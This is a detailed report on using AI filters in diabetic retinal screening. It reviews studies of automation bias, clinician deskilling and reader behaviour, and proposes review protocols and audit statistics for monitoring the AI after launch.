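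An English retinal screening service could also copy EDITH's use of clinic days by randomly assigning some days to an AI filter and others to the current pathway, then comparing readings, referrals and confirmed disease. An expert panel would still need to re-grade a sample from both groups to find disease that each pathway missed.

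## How seeing the AI's answer changes clinicians' decisions

In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists who saw the AI's score found more cancers with hardly any more false positives. A good average can hide cases in which the AI led a reader to the wrong decision. Finding them requires analyzing readings where the AI was right separately from those where it was wrong.

A clinician can follow or reject the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Automation bias leads clinicians to follow wrong answers, and rejecting right answers is called under-reliance.

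In a hypothetical example, a grader reads 1,000 image sets alone and later rereads them with the AI's answers, which are right for 900 sets.

| Grader's decisions | AI right (900 sets) | AI wrong (100 sets) | All 1,000 sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 738 | 60 | 798 |
| Correct with AI | 828 (follows a right answer) | 40 (rejects a wrong answer) | 868 |
| Incorrect with AI | 72 (rejects a right answer) | 60 (follows a wrong answer) | 132 |

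The grader's accuracy rises from 79.8% to 86.8%. But on the 100 sets where the AI is wrong, it falls from 60% to 40%. Average accuracy rises whenever:

AI's accuracy × gain when the AI is right > (1 − AI's accuracy) × loss when the AI is wrong

An average can hide more automation bias when the AI is more accurate. If the AI is 90% accurate, a gain of just over 2 percentage points on the sets it gets right outweighs a loss of 20 points on the sets it gets wrong. If the AI is 98% accurate, a gain of less than half a point is enough.

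In this example, the grader agrees with 60 wrong AI answers but would have made 40 of those mistakes without the AI. Only the other 20 are due to automation bias. In routine practice, nobody records what the clinician would have decided without the AI, so agreement alone cannot show how much the AI influenced the decision.

### Ophthalmologists reading retinal photographs

In an early experiment, Sayres, Taly and colleagues (2019) had ten ophthalmologists grade 1,796 photographs from people with diabetes (*Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading*). They graded unaided, with the AI's grade, or with the grade and a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. Ophthalmology 360 reports that sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy was 79% unaided, 88% with the grade and 89% with both. Specificity stayed high in all three conditions.

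The benefit of seeing the AI's answer depended on the reader's expertise. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Google Finds that AI Can Improve Ophthalmologist's Accuracy*, general ophthalmologists were 46.3% accurate without help, the AI 57.9% and retina specialists 62.3%. These figures are low, probably because readers had to choose the exact grade on a five-step scale. With the AI's help, general ophthalmologists only matched its accuracy, while retina specialists exceeded it. A reader who copied every AI grade would also match the AI, so the general ophthalmologists' improvement doesn't show that they could recognise its mistakes.

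The review *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* notes that AI help also made readers less accurate on photographs from people without retinopathy. Specificity for moderate disease can stay high despite these errors. If the AI leads a reader to grade a healthy eye as having mild retinopathy, the grade is wrong but the patient still doesn't need a referral.

A more recent experiment separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *An Inherently Interpretable AI model improves Screening Speed and Accuracy*, asked six ophthalmologists to look for any retinopathy, including mild disease. Each test used 60 photographs, 20 of healthy eyes, 20 of eyes with mild disease and 20 of eyes with moderate disease. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 45 and wrong on 15.

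The ophthalmologists were 61.1% accurate alone and 75.8% accurate when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence. That is a large gain, but they would have been 75% accurate if they had copied the AI every time. Their own confidence hardly changed, so asking them how sure they felt would not have revealed the AI's effect.

When the AI was right, its answer clearly improved accuracy. When it was wrong, Djoumessi and colleagues found no significant change and concluded that its errors had not harmed the readers' decisions. The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Six people reading 15 photographs gives only 90 readings for each test, so a fall of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected. In the journal version, *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, the researchers say they did not formally calculate how many readings they needed. Three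 of the six readers were also authors.

The mix of photographs may also have exaggerated the benefit. Without AI, the ophthalmologists called 43% of the photographs of healthy eyes diseased, perhaps because disease was common in the test. Graders in a screening programme see mostly healthy or mildly affected eyes and probably make this mistake less often, so the AI would have fewer mistakes to prevent.

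### Four general practitioners in Navarre

*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using Artificial Intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' decisions in the Spanish programme mentioned earlier. The University Hospital of Navarre introduced its own AI software, NaIA-RD, in July 2020, and the study covers routine screening there before and after that date. Four general practitioners (GPs) read the images. Each sees the AI's recommendation first, then looks at the images and decides whether to send them to an ophthalmologist, who decides whether the patient needs an eye examination.

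The table covers July 2020 to December 2023.

| GP | Image sets read | AI referrals the GP followed | AI non-referrals the GP followed | Sets sent to an ophthalmologist | Sets that led to an examination appointment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,543 | 23.4% | 99.9% | 6.3% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 6,902 | 61.2% | 98.0% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 5,089 | 86.6% | 94.6% | 29.2% | 13.3% |
| 4 | 428 | 29.1% | 98.5% | 11.7% | 6.1% |

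The GPs followed nearly all of the AI's advice not to refer but rejected about half of its advice to refer. Based on the percentages, they rejected roughly 3,100 recommended referrals.

Many of those rejections were probably mistakes. An ophthalmologist graded 328 of the rejected cases without knowing the earlier results, and judged 306 of them (93%) referable. This sample came only from 2020 and 2021, and only from cases in which the GP had seen mild retinopathy. The GP's and the AI's grades both indicated disease in these eyes but differed in severity. The percentage may be lower among cases in which the GP saw no disease, so the 93% shouldn't be applied to all 3,100.

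The software also recommends referral when it cannot grade an image, and the GPs rejected some of these recommendations. The share of image sets it classed as ungradable rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, but the GPs did not refer more people. Pinto and colleagues think the GPs accepted poorer images, possibly because of the pandemic, and so spared the ophthalmologists extra work. That may have been sensible, although a GP can also miss disease in a poor photograph.

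The GPs read randomly assigned sets from the same patient population, so the differences between them mainly reflect how they made decisions. For every 1,000 sets, GP 3 sent 229 more to an ophthalmologist than GP 1 did, and 95 more led to an examination appointment. About four in ten of the extra referrals were useful by the ophthalmologists' standard. GP 1 read nearly half of all the sets, so that GP's reluctance to refer affected much of the programme.

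That reluctance was not a reaction to the AI, because GP 1's decisions had been drifting away from the AI's since before the hospital introduced it. By 2019, the two agreed little more than they would by chance. Agreement rose once GP 1 could see the AI's recommendations but stayed low, so the AI seems to have only partly corrected an existing problem.

Across the programme, the share of screened sets that led to an examination appointment rose from 3.08% in 2018–19 to 4.65% in 2022–23, while referrals to ophthalmologists fell by 13.3%. Pinto and colleagues call the AI's influence on the GPs desirable, which is reasonable because the GPs had been missing a lot of disease. In a check of 122 of their past decisions, they had referred about 13 of the 30 people with referable disease, while the AI detected 28. But as noted earlier, the AI may not account for all of the improvement. Most of the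 researchers also work for the regional government, which paid for the software.

The evidence on the AI's all-clears is less reassuring than it looks. Pinto and colleagues examined 180 cases that a GP had referred against the AI's advice, but their agreement rates imply that there were more than 300 such cases. Among the 180, ophthalmologists found no retinopathy in 150 and moderate retinopathy in two. The only case recorded as severe was a data error. The researchers concluded that the AI could safely do the first reading alone.

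The count includes only the AI's misses that a GP noticed. GP 1 overruled about one all-clear in a thousand, which could mean that the AI was almost always right or that GP 1 rarely looked carefully after seeing an all-clear. To find out which, someone would have to read a sample of the images the AI had cleared without knowing the AI's answer.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong answers

Researchers can measure automation bias more directly by giving readers wrong answers on purpose. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. To build trust, the researchers made the first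 ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a test with a highly accurate AI would have shown little difference between them. When the suggestions were wrong, it became clear how much the less experienced radiologists depended on the AI, and even the very experienced ones gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

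Diagnostic Imaging reports that Dratsch and colleagues did not test the radiologists without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate. That alone is unlikely to explain a drop of 60 percentage points, but the true effect of the suggestions could be smaller than it appears in the table.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. Inexperienced readers rated scans with false-positive AI findings as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The numbers are small, but they support the idea that experience protects against false alerts.

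A false negative from the AI can also change where readers look. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly suggested that there was no cancer. The radiologists looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so some may not have examined the evidence closely enough to weigh it against the AI's suggestion.

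The readers' errors in these experiments had no consequences for patients, and the AI was wrong far more often than good software would be. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI's suggestion was wrong in nearly a third of the later cases. People might become more careful when they notice frequent errors, and less careful with an AI that has been right for months. The experiments show that wrong advice can mislead trained readers, but the size of the effect could be quite different in a screening clinic.

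### Five years of AI in lung scans

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is a large hospital study of how radiologists responded to AI over several years when reading scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Eight sites in one health system introduced the same AI between 2019 and 2022. Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones.

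In the data from Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists overruled the AI about equally often in each direction, rejecting a positive result in 1.7% of all scans and a negative result in 1.6%. The researchers conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily, but the agreement rates seem to differ mainly because the AI gave about eight times as many negative results as positive ones. Only about one scan in ten showed a clot, so even a radiologist who ignored the AI would agree with most of its negatives.

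The imbalance was larger in Navarre, where GPs rejected about ten times as many of the AI's referrals as its non-referrals, even though it recommended referral for only about a quarter of the sets. Anyone comparing two programmes should therefore ask how many referrals and how many non-referrals clinicians rejected, as well as the percentages.

Radiologists in the lung study rejected 30% of positive AI results in their first year with the AI, but only about 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that radiologists worried about liability for wrongly overruling an alert. The study cannot separate these explanations, because it compared the AI with the radiologists' own reports and had no independent record of who had a clot. The overall diagnosis rate stayed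 at just over 10% and death rates changed little, so there was no obvious surge in false diagnoses, but a small rise could have gone unnoticed.

Repeat scans provide limited evidence about whether the AI or the radiologist was right. The percentages imply that 26 patients had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist rejected the AI's alert. On eight of those repeat scans, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot. The radiologist may have missed it the first time, or it may have formed later. Another 48 patients had a repeat scan after a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 26 of them, both found no clot on the repeat scan, but treatment could have cleared a real clot in the meantime.

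Individual radiologists also seemed to differ widely, with some rejecting about half of the AI's alerts in a given year and others rejecting none. Chance probably explains part of this, because the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and so saw about seven alerts a year. If every radiologist had the same 12% chance of rejecting an alert, about four in ten would reject none of their seven and one in five would reject at least two. Chance can't explain the gap between GPs 1 and 3 in Navarre, who each read thousands of image sets.

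### How much weight the AI's answer deserves

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also describe an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's information too little weight. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave it too much. These results are compatible because the same person can make both mistakes, as the grader in the invented example did by rejecting 72 right answers and following 60 wrong ones. The more errors an experiment plants in the AI's answers, the more chances readers have to follow a wrong answer and the fewer they have to reject a right one.

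Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much the AI's answer should change a grader's estimate. Suppose a grader thinks an eye has a 20% chance of referable disease, and an AI with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity flags it. The AI flags 95% of eyes with referable disease and 20% of eyes without it, so a flag multiplies the odds of disease by 4.75. The odds rise from 1:4 to 4.75:4, a probability of about 54%. A grader who raises the estimate only to 30% is under-relying on the AI. If the AI clears the eye instead, the estimate should fall to about 1.5%.

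These figures assume that the AI and the grader make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake a smudge on the lens for a haemorrhage, the AI's flag adds little information, and 54% is too high. An all-clear also adds little if the lesion is too faint for either to detect. How much a grader should trust the AI therefore depends on the kind of image as well as on the AI's overall accuracy.

### The direction of the error

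Automation bias and under-reliance can each cause either missed disease or a false referral, depending on what the AI said.

| AI's answer | True state | If the clinician follows it | If the clinician rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | Disease | Correct referral | Missed disease |
| Disease | No disease | False referral | Correct all-clear |
| No disease | Disease | Missed disease | Correct referral |
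| No disease | No disease | Correct all-clear | False referral |

When a grader reads every image and can see the AI's answer, all eight results are possible. When the AI filters the images first, the main risks are that graders accept its false alerts and dismiss its true ones. Graders can still trust its negative results too much when they audit a sample of the image sets it cleared. If they know the AI cleared those sets, they may look less carefully, and the programme will underestimate how much disease the AI misses.

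In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the filter pathway missed about 98 when graders upheld 95% of the AI's correct flags. If graders trusted the AI too little and upheld only 80%, the pathway would miss 240 with the same software. Graders who trusted the AI too much would instead let through more false referrals.

A high false alert rate could push graders towards dismissing flags. In that example, at 2% prevalence, only 9% of flags were correct, so a grader who rejected every flag would be right 91% of the time and would find no disease. None of the studies described here tested whether graders learn to do this after long runs of false alerts. The lung study is consistent with the idea, since radiologists confirmed most of the AI's alerts and came to reject fewer of them. Most retinal flags for referable disease are false alerts, so graders might come to reject more of them.

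This matters for the proposal to replace the first human grader in England's screening programme with AI. The UK National Screening Committee's 2026 review found limited evidence on how second graders respond to extra referrals from AI, so the effects on patients and services were hard to predict.

If AI replaced the first grader, the second grader would certainly see a different mix of images. In the invented screening round of 1,000 people, the second grader now reads 370 sets, of which 70 (19%) show no retinopathy. With AI as the first grader, the second would read 449 sets, of which about 196 (44%) would show none. A grader used to finding retinopathy in about four sets out of five might start dismissing flags too quickly, or might assume that the AI had seen something and record a doubtful speck as a microaneurysm.

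The reviewers suggest that a trial within the screening service use the disagreements sent to arbitration to compare the AI's errors with the graders'. This would show which AI flags graders wrongly reject, but not the cases where the AI and the grader make the same error.

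## Organising the review so that it remains an independent check

Graders weaken the check on the AI when they accept or dismiss its flags too readily. A screening programme can influence this because it decides what graders see before they record a grade and what happens when they disagree with the AI.

### Reading before or after the AI's answer

Graders who see the AI's answer first may look only for signs that confirm it. Having to record their own answer first makes them search the whole image, and the AI's answer can then prompt a second look. The alert in the German PRAIM study worked this way, appearing only after a radiologist had judged as normal a mammogram that the AI had rated highly suspicious.

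In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested similar designs with people choosing how to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. One design made people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply explaining the AI's suggestion, but people disliked the most effective ones.

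*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi, Lungren and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed. Their readings took no longer. Answering first therefore seems to replace some automation bias with under-reliance on the AI, so a programme that uses this order also needs a rule for handling disagreements.

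A filter makes it hard to hide the AI's answer from graders, because they know the AI flagged nearly everything in their queue. The programme can partly disguise this by mixing the audit sample into the queue without labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the AI would have cleared about one in five sets in the mixed queue. Mixing adds no readings and discourages graders from skimming the audit sets.

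Showing the AI's answer afterwards adds time mainly when the grader has rejected a flag. In the example, a grader who judges 95% of the flagged sets correctly rejects about 1,760 flags. If rechecking each one takes 15 seconds, that adds about seven hours for every 10,000 people screened.

### A label, a score or marked lesions

If the AI gives only a label such as "disease", the grader has no specific finding to check. A score shows how strongly the images suggest disease, but not where the signs are. Marks around suspected lesions let the grader compare the AI's answer with the image, but they may also draw attention away from unmarked areas.

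Djoumessi and colleagues had six ophthalmologists read photographs without AI help, with the AI's answer and confidence, and with up to 12 boxes marking the areas that had most influenced the AI.

| Result | No AI | Answer and confidence | Answer, confidence and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy eyes judged correctly | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Mild retinopathy judged correctly | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
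| Average time per photograph | 15.2 seconds | 15.9 seconds | 11.7 seconds |

The boxes cut reading time by about a quarter. They may also have helped readers find mild retinopathy, although chance could explain the difference between the last two columns. On photographs the AI got wrong, readers were still faster with the boxes but not detectably more accurate, so faster reading doesn't show that they were checking the AI more effectively.

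These boxes may also be more trustworthy than those in other products. The model in this study adds up evidence from small patches of the photograph, so the boxes show what drove its answer. Many other systems produce a heatmap after the decision, and the heatmap may not reflect how they reached it.

In a larger experiment, explanations did not help clinicians reject wrong advice. For *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave clinicians in 13 US states written cases with AI diagnoses, some with explanations. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when a standard AI came with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when the AI was systematically biased, and explanations did not prevent the drop.

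Some of those explanations should have been a warning, because they showed that the AI was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80 (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*). A box on a retinal photograph may be easier to judge, since a grader can see whether it contains a haemorrhage or a speck of dust. But the AI will not draw a box around a lesion it has overlooked, so boxes offer little protection against a wrong all-clear.

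A written description of the image is another option. Barakat and Lotter (2025), in *Simulating Clinical AI Assistance using Multimodal LLMs*, tested this with language models in place of clinicians. GPT-4o detected referable retinopathy better when given another model's description than when given only that model's yes-or-no answer. However, it did just as well with the description alone as with the description and the photograph. A human reviewer who behaved like that would add no independent check of the image. The experiment is weak evidence of how graders would behave, but it is a good reason to test descriptions on people before using them.

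The safest choice on this evidence is to hide the AI's label, score and marks until the grader has answered, then show the marks if the grader and the AI disagree. This loses some of the time that the marks could save.

### Recording a reason for overriding the AI

Asking graders why they rejected a flag should make them look again and gives the programme a record of the software's mistakes. But if only rejections need a reason, agreeing becomes easier. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggests that clinicians may already find it less risky to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision later.

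A fairer rule would require graders to record a finding whether they refer the patient or reject the AI's flag. English graders already record the features they see, so a grader who refers someone has given a reason. A grader who rejects a flag could choose from a short list of likely causes, such as dust, a reflection, drusen or damage from short-sightedness. The list also needs an option for mild retinopathy, because the AI may have been right about the lesion. Recording reasons for 1,760 rejected flags would take about two and a half hours at five seconds each.

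This recommendation is based on judgement. Programmes could test it by asking reviewers for reasons in some sessions but not others, then having experts re-grade the rejected flags from both.

### Sending disagreements to another reader

A second reader can correct the first grader's mistake of rejecting a true flag, but most rejected flags are false alerts. In the example, only 48 of the 1,760 people whose flags were rejected have referable disease. An equally accurate second reader whose mistakes were unrelated to the first grader's would find about 45 of these 48 and wrongly refer another 86 people. This would require 39 extra readings for each person found and increase the total number of readings by half.

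The result is very different if the first grader relies too little on the AI. If that grader upheld only 80% of the AI's correct flags, the rejected flags would include 190 people with referable disease. The second reader would find about 180 of them, or one for every 10 or 11 readings. Another reading would clearly have been worthwhile in Navarre, where GPs wrongly rejected many of the AI's referrals.

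A programme could start by sending every AI flag that the first grader rejects to a second reader, and cut back if few of those patients turn out to have disease. It could then keep the second reading for very high AI scores, as the British EDITH trial does with arbitration, and for people with poor eyesight. The second reader should grade the images before seeing the AI's result or the first grader's. England's arbitration graders see both earlier grades, which helps to settle a disagreement between two people, but showing the AI's result in the same way could lead the second reader to accept a wrong one.

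### Training on the AI's mistakes

A brief warning that software makes mistakes may not be enough to prevent over-reliance on it. In *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) told people about the drawbacks of computer aids before they searched mammograms for cancer. A mild message had no effect, but a stronger warning with clearer instructions reduced over-reliance.

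Retinal graders could also practise on real mistakes made by the product they use. The training set would need to include correct flags and correct all-clears, because graders who saw only the AI's errors might learn to distrust it. The set should be updated whenever the software changes. Less is known about whether such practice improves graders' decisions, and for how long, than about whether a strong warning can help.

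### Why reading time falls less than the number of images

Graders can quickly clear many of the images a filter removes. In the example, 10% of the people screened have referable disease, but about 27% of the image sets in the graders' queue show it, even with the audit sample mixed in.

Suppose a filter removes 70% of image sets, and each remaining set takes r times as long to read as a removed one. The share of reading time saved is:

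0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.3 × r)

In PRAIM, r was about 1.7 for mammograms that the AI had not labelled normal. Applying that ratio to retinal images gives the following savings. The last row assumes that graders also slow down by a quarter because they expect more disease.

| Assumption, added one at a time | Reading time saved |
|---|---|
| Every set takes the same time | 70% |
| Flagged sets take 1.7 times as long | 58% |
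| Graders also read a 10% audit sample | 52% |
| Graders take 25% longer over every set in the queue | 40% |

In the last case, a programme that cut grading hours by 70% would have only half the hours it needed. Programmes should also set workloads by time, because a session of 100 flagged sets could be much longer and more tiring than one of 100 ordinary sets.

The ratio of 1.7 may be too high. PRAIM's radiologists could see the "normal" labels, which may have encouraged them to read those mammograms faster. In the experiment by Djoumessi and colleagues, ophthalmologists without AI spent 15.8 seconds on healthy eyes and 13.8 seconds on eyes with moderate retinopathy. If that held in screening, removing the healthy eyes would save just over 70% of the time.

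The task probably explains much of the difference. Those ophthalmologists only had to decide whether there was any retinopathy, so they could stop at the first clear lesion but had to search the whole of a healthy retina. A screening grader who finds disease still has to record every relevant feature and choose a grade. Before launch, a programme can measure its own ratio from the times its grading software records.

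### Whether clinicians lose skill

Graders who work with AI may become worse at grading without it, which would matter if the software failed or the programme withdrew it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in the bowel. Doctors' skill is usually measured by the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

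Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 in a trial that switched it on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

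The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. If they are right, reduced attention is as much of a problem as lost knowledge.

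Over the same period, the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months.

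The patients may have differed too. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although chance could explain the difference. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower the detection rates with and without AI, and so would a loss of skill that AI only partly made up for. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI would have helped to separate these explanations. The researchers called the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

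Two other studies found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
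|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment their results without it were about the same as at the start. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. The study is therefore weaker evidence against skill loss than its conclusion suggests.

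Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A loss of attention might disappear once doctors stop expecting help. But in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) also studied doctors who worked both with and without AI. They followed them at one centre over three years and found no decline in their performance without it, though the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a small loss. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Okumura team say the studies differ too much to support definitive conclusions.

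Published concerns about how AI affects retinal graders are mostly opinion. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, everyone interviewed from the group responsible for delivering innovations worried that clinicians would over-rely on AI and lose skills. Scotland would be a natural place to measure both effects, because since 2011 software there has filtered images before graders see them.

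The colonoscopy results may not apply when AI filters images before graders see them. The Polish doctors saw the AI's marks while they searched, whereas graders can still search each flagged image unaided, and a larger share of the images they see show disease than before. But they lose practice at clearing normal retinas and at spotting occasional disease among them. If the software failed, they would face a queue almost three times as long, with a much smaller share of images showing disease.

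Van de Sande and colleagues recommend practising regularly with the AI switched off and checking performance separately with and without it. In a retinal programme, graders could occasionally read every image from a clinic without the AI. It is uncertain whether this preserves skill. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution.

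The Polish study is also relevant to programmes that evaluate AI by using it on some clinic days and not others. If the same graders work on both kinds of day, their unaided reading may get worse during the trial, which would make the AI look better than it is. Comparing results from the days without AI with results from before the trial would help to reveal this.

### A sample protocol for one flagged patient

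Suppose the AI flags the images of a man with good eyesight. He has a few microaneurysms and a small exudate near the centre of the macula. The first grader notices only the microaneurysms, which on their own would lead to another routine screen instead of a referral.

| Step | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Queue | The man's images join a queue that also contains unlabelled audit sets. | Judgement. Experiments show that an AI's answer can sway readers, but not how well a mixed queue prevents it. |
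| 2. First answer | The grader records the microaneurysms, and the software saves the grade (R1M0) before showing the AI's answer. | Evidence from outside retinal screening. Answering first reduces agreement with wrong advice, but also with right advice. |
| 3. Second look | The software shows the flag and a box around the exudate. The grader looks again and changes the grade to M1. The programme keeps both answers. | Some evidence. PRAIM supports a late alert, and one small retinal experiment supports boxes. |
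| 4. Reason | The recorded exudate explains the change. If the grader had kept R1M0, they would have chosen a reason from the list. | Judgement. |
| 5. Another reader | A second grader reads the images without seeing the earlier answers. This would also happen if the first grader had kept R1M0 and the AI's score was very high. | Current English practice for disease that a grader finds. Judgement for rejected flags, with support from Navarre. |
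| 6. Decision | If both graders choose M1, the images go to the referral outcome grader. If they differ, an arbitration grader answers before seeing the AI's result. | Current English practice, except that hiding the AI's result from the arbitration grader rests on judgement. |

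## Monitoring the programme after launch

A well-designed check can weaken after launch. A clinic may buy a new camera, the supplier may update the software, or graders may start to skim. To notice these changes, the programme has to keep counting what the AI and the graders do.

### What to count

The example values below come from the earlier round of 10,000 people, with an AI sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%.

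| Measure | Example value | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI flag rate | 27.5% of people | A rise may come from a new camera, a software update, an older population or more disease |
| Ungradable rate | 2.8% in London | A rise suggests poor photographs. A fall may mean the software is clearing images too poor to judge |
| False alerts | 20% of people without referable disease | A rise suggests lower AI specificity, or graders rejecting true flags |
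| False referrals, confirmed by a specialist | 1% of people without referable disease | A rise while false alerts hold steady suggests graders accept flags too readily |
| Flags that graders reject | 64% of flags | A fall may mean a better AI or less careful graders |
| Missed disease in the audit sample (all-clears overturned) | 5 of 725 | A rise suggests the AI misses more. A fall may mean the auditors do |
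| Reading time per set | Measured before launch | A fall may come from practice or from skimming |
| Time from photograph to result | Measured before launch | A rise may cost the programme patients |

The flag rate is the quickest of these measures to collect because it needs no human grading, but it mostly reflects specificity. A fall in specificity from 80% to 75% would raise the flag rate from 27.5% to 32%, whereas a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 90% would lower it only to 27%, which would be easy to miss.

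The programme should break each measure down by site, camera, age and ethnic group, but small groups give noisy results. At a site that screens 500 people, chance alone could move the flag rate by about 4 percentage points in either direction. A programme that checks 100 figures a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, should expect about five false alarms a month. It can reduce them by waiting for a second unusual month before acting, unless the change is large.

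Software scores carry more information than the flag rate. Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening*, compared the distribution of AI scores at four US centres with a reference distribution. The correlation averaged at least 0.975 at every centre, and they suggest using a low value as an alert. All four researchers worked for the software's maker. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested three deep-learning methods for detecting distribution shifts. Either kind of alert is a reason to look for a problem, but it can't show whether the AI is missing more disease, because nobody has checked the AI's answers.

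### What an audit sample can show

In the example, the AI clears 7,250 people, 50 of whom have referable disease. A random 10% sample of the people cleared, or 725 people, should include about five of those missed cases.

If the auditors find no missed disease in n readings, the programme can be 95% confident that the true miss rate among cleared people is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of finding none when the true rate is r is about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. With 725 readings, the limit is 3/725, or about 0.4%, so the AI could still have missed as many as 30 people.

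Detecting a change is harder. If the AI's sensitivity fell from 95% to 90%, it would miss 100 people instead of 50, but the expected number of those people in the sample would rise only from about five to ten. The next table shows the alarm number for each sample size, which is the count at which the programme would investigate. With each alarm number, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 3% in a round when nothing has changed.

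| Audit share | Sets read | Misses expected at 95% sensitivity | Misses expected at 90% | Alarm number | Chance of detecting the fall | Misses still possible if auditors find none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 725 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 54% | 30 |
| 20% | 1,450 | 10 | 20 | 17 | 78% | 15 |
| 30% | 2,175 | 15 | 30 | 23 | 92% | 10 |

With a 10% sample, the programme would overlook a doubling of missed disease almost half the time. If it screens 10,000 people a year, it would also wait a year for the result. Pooling results nationally would help a great deal. At the same rates, a national programme that screened a million people a year would expect about 40 misses in each month's audit, or about 80 after the fall in sensitivity, so it would probably detect the change within a month. A problem at one site could still go unnoticed in the national total.

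These calculations assume that auditors find every missed case. If they find only 80% of them, the upper limit rises from 30 people to about 38. A panel should therefore re-grade a small part of the audit sample, including sets that the auditor also called normal.

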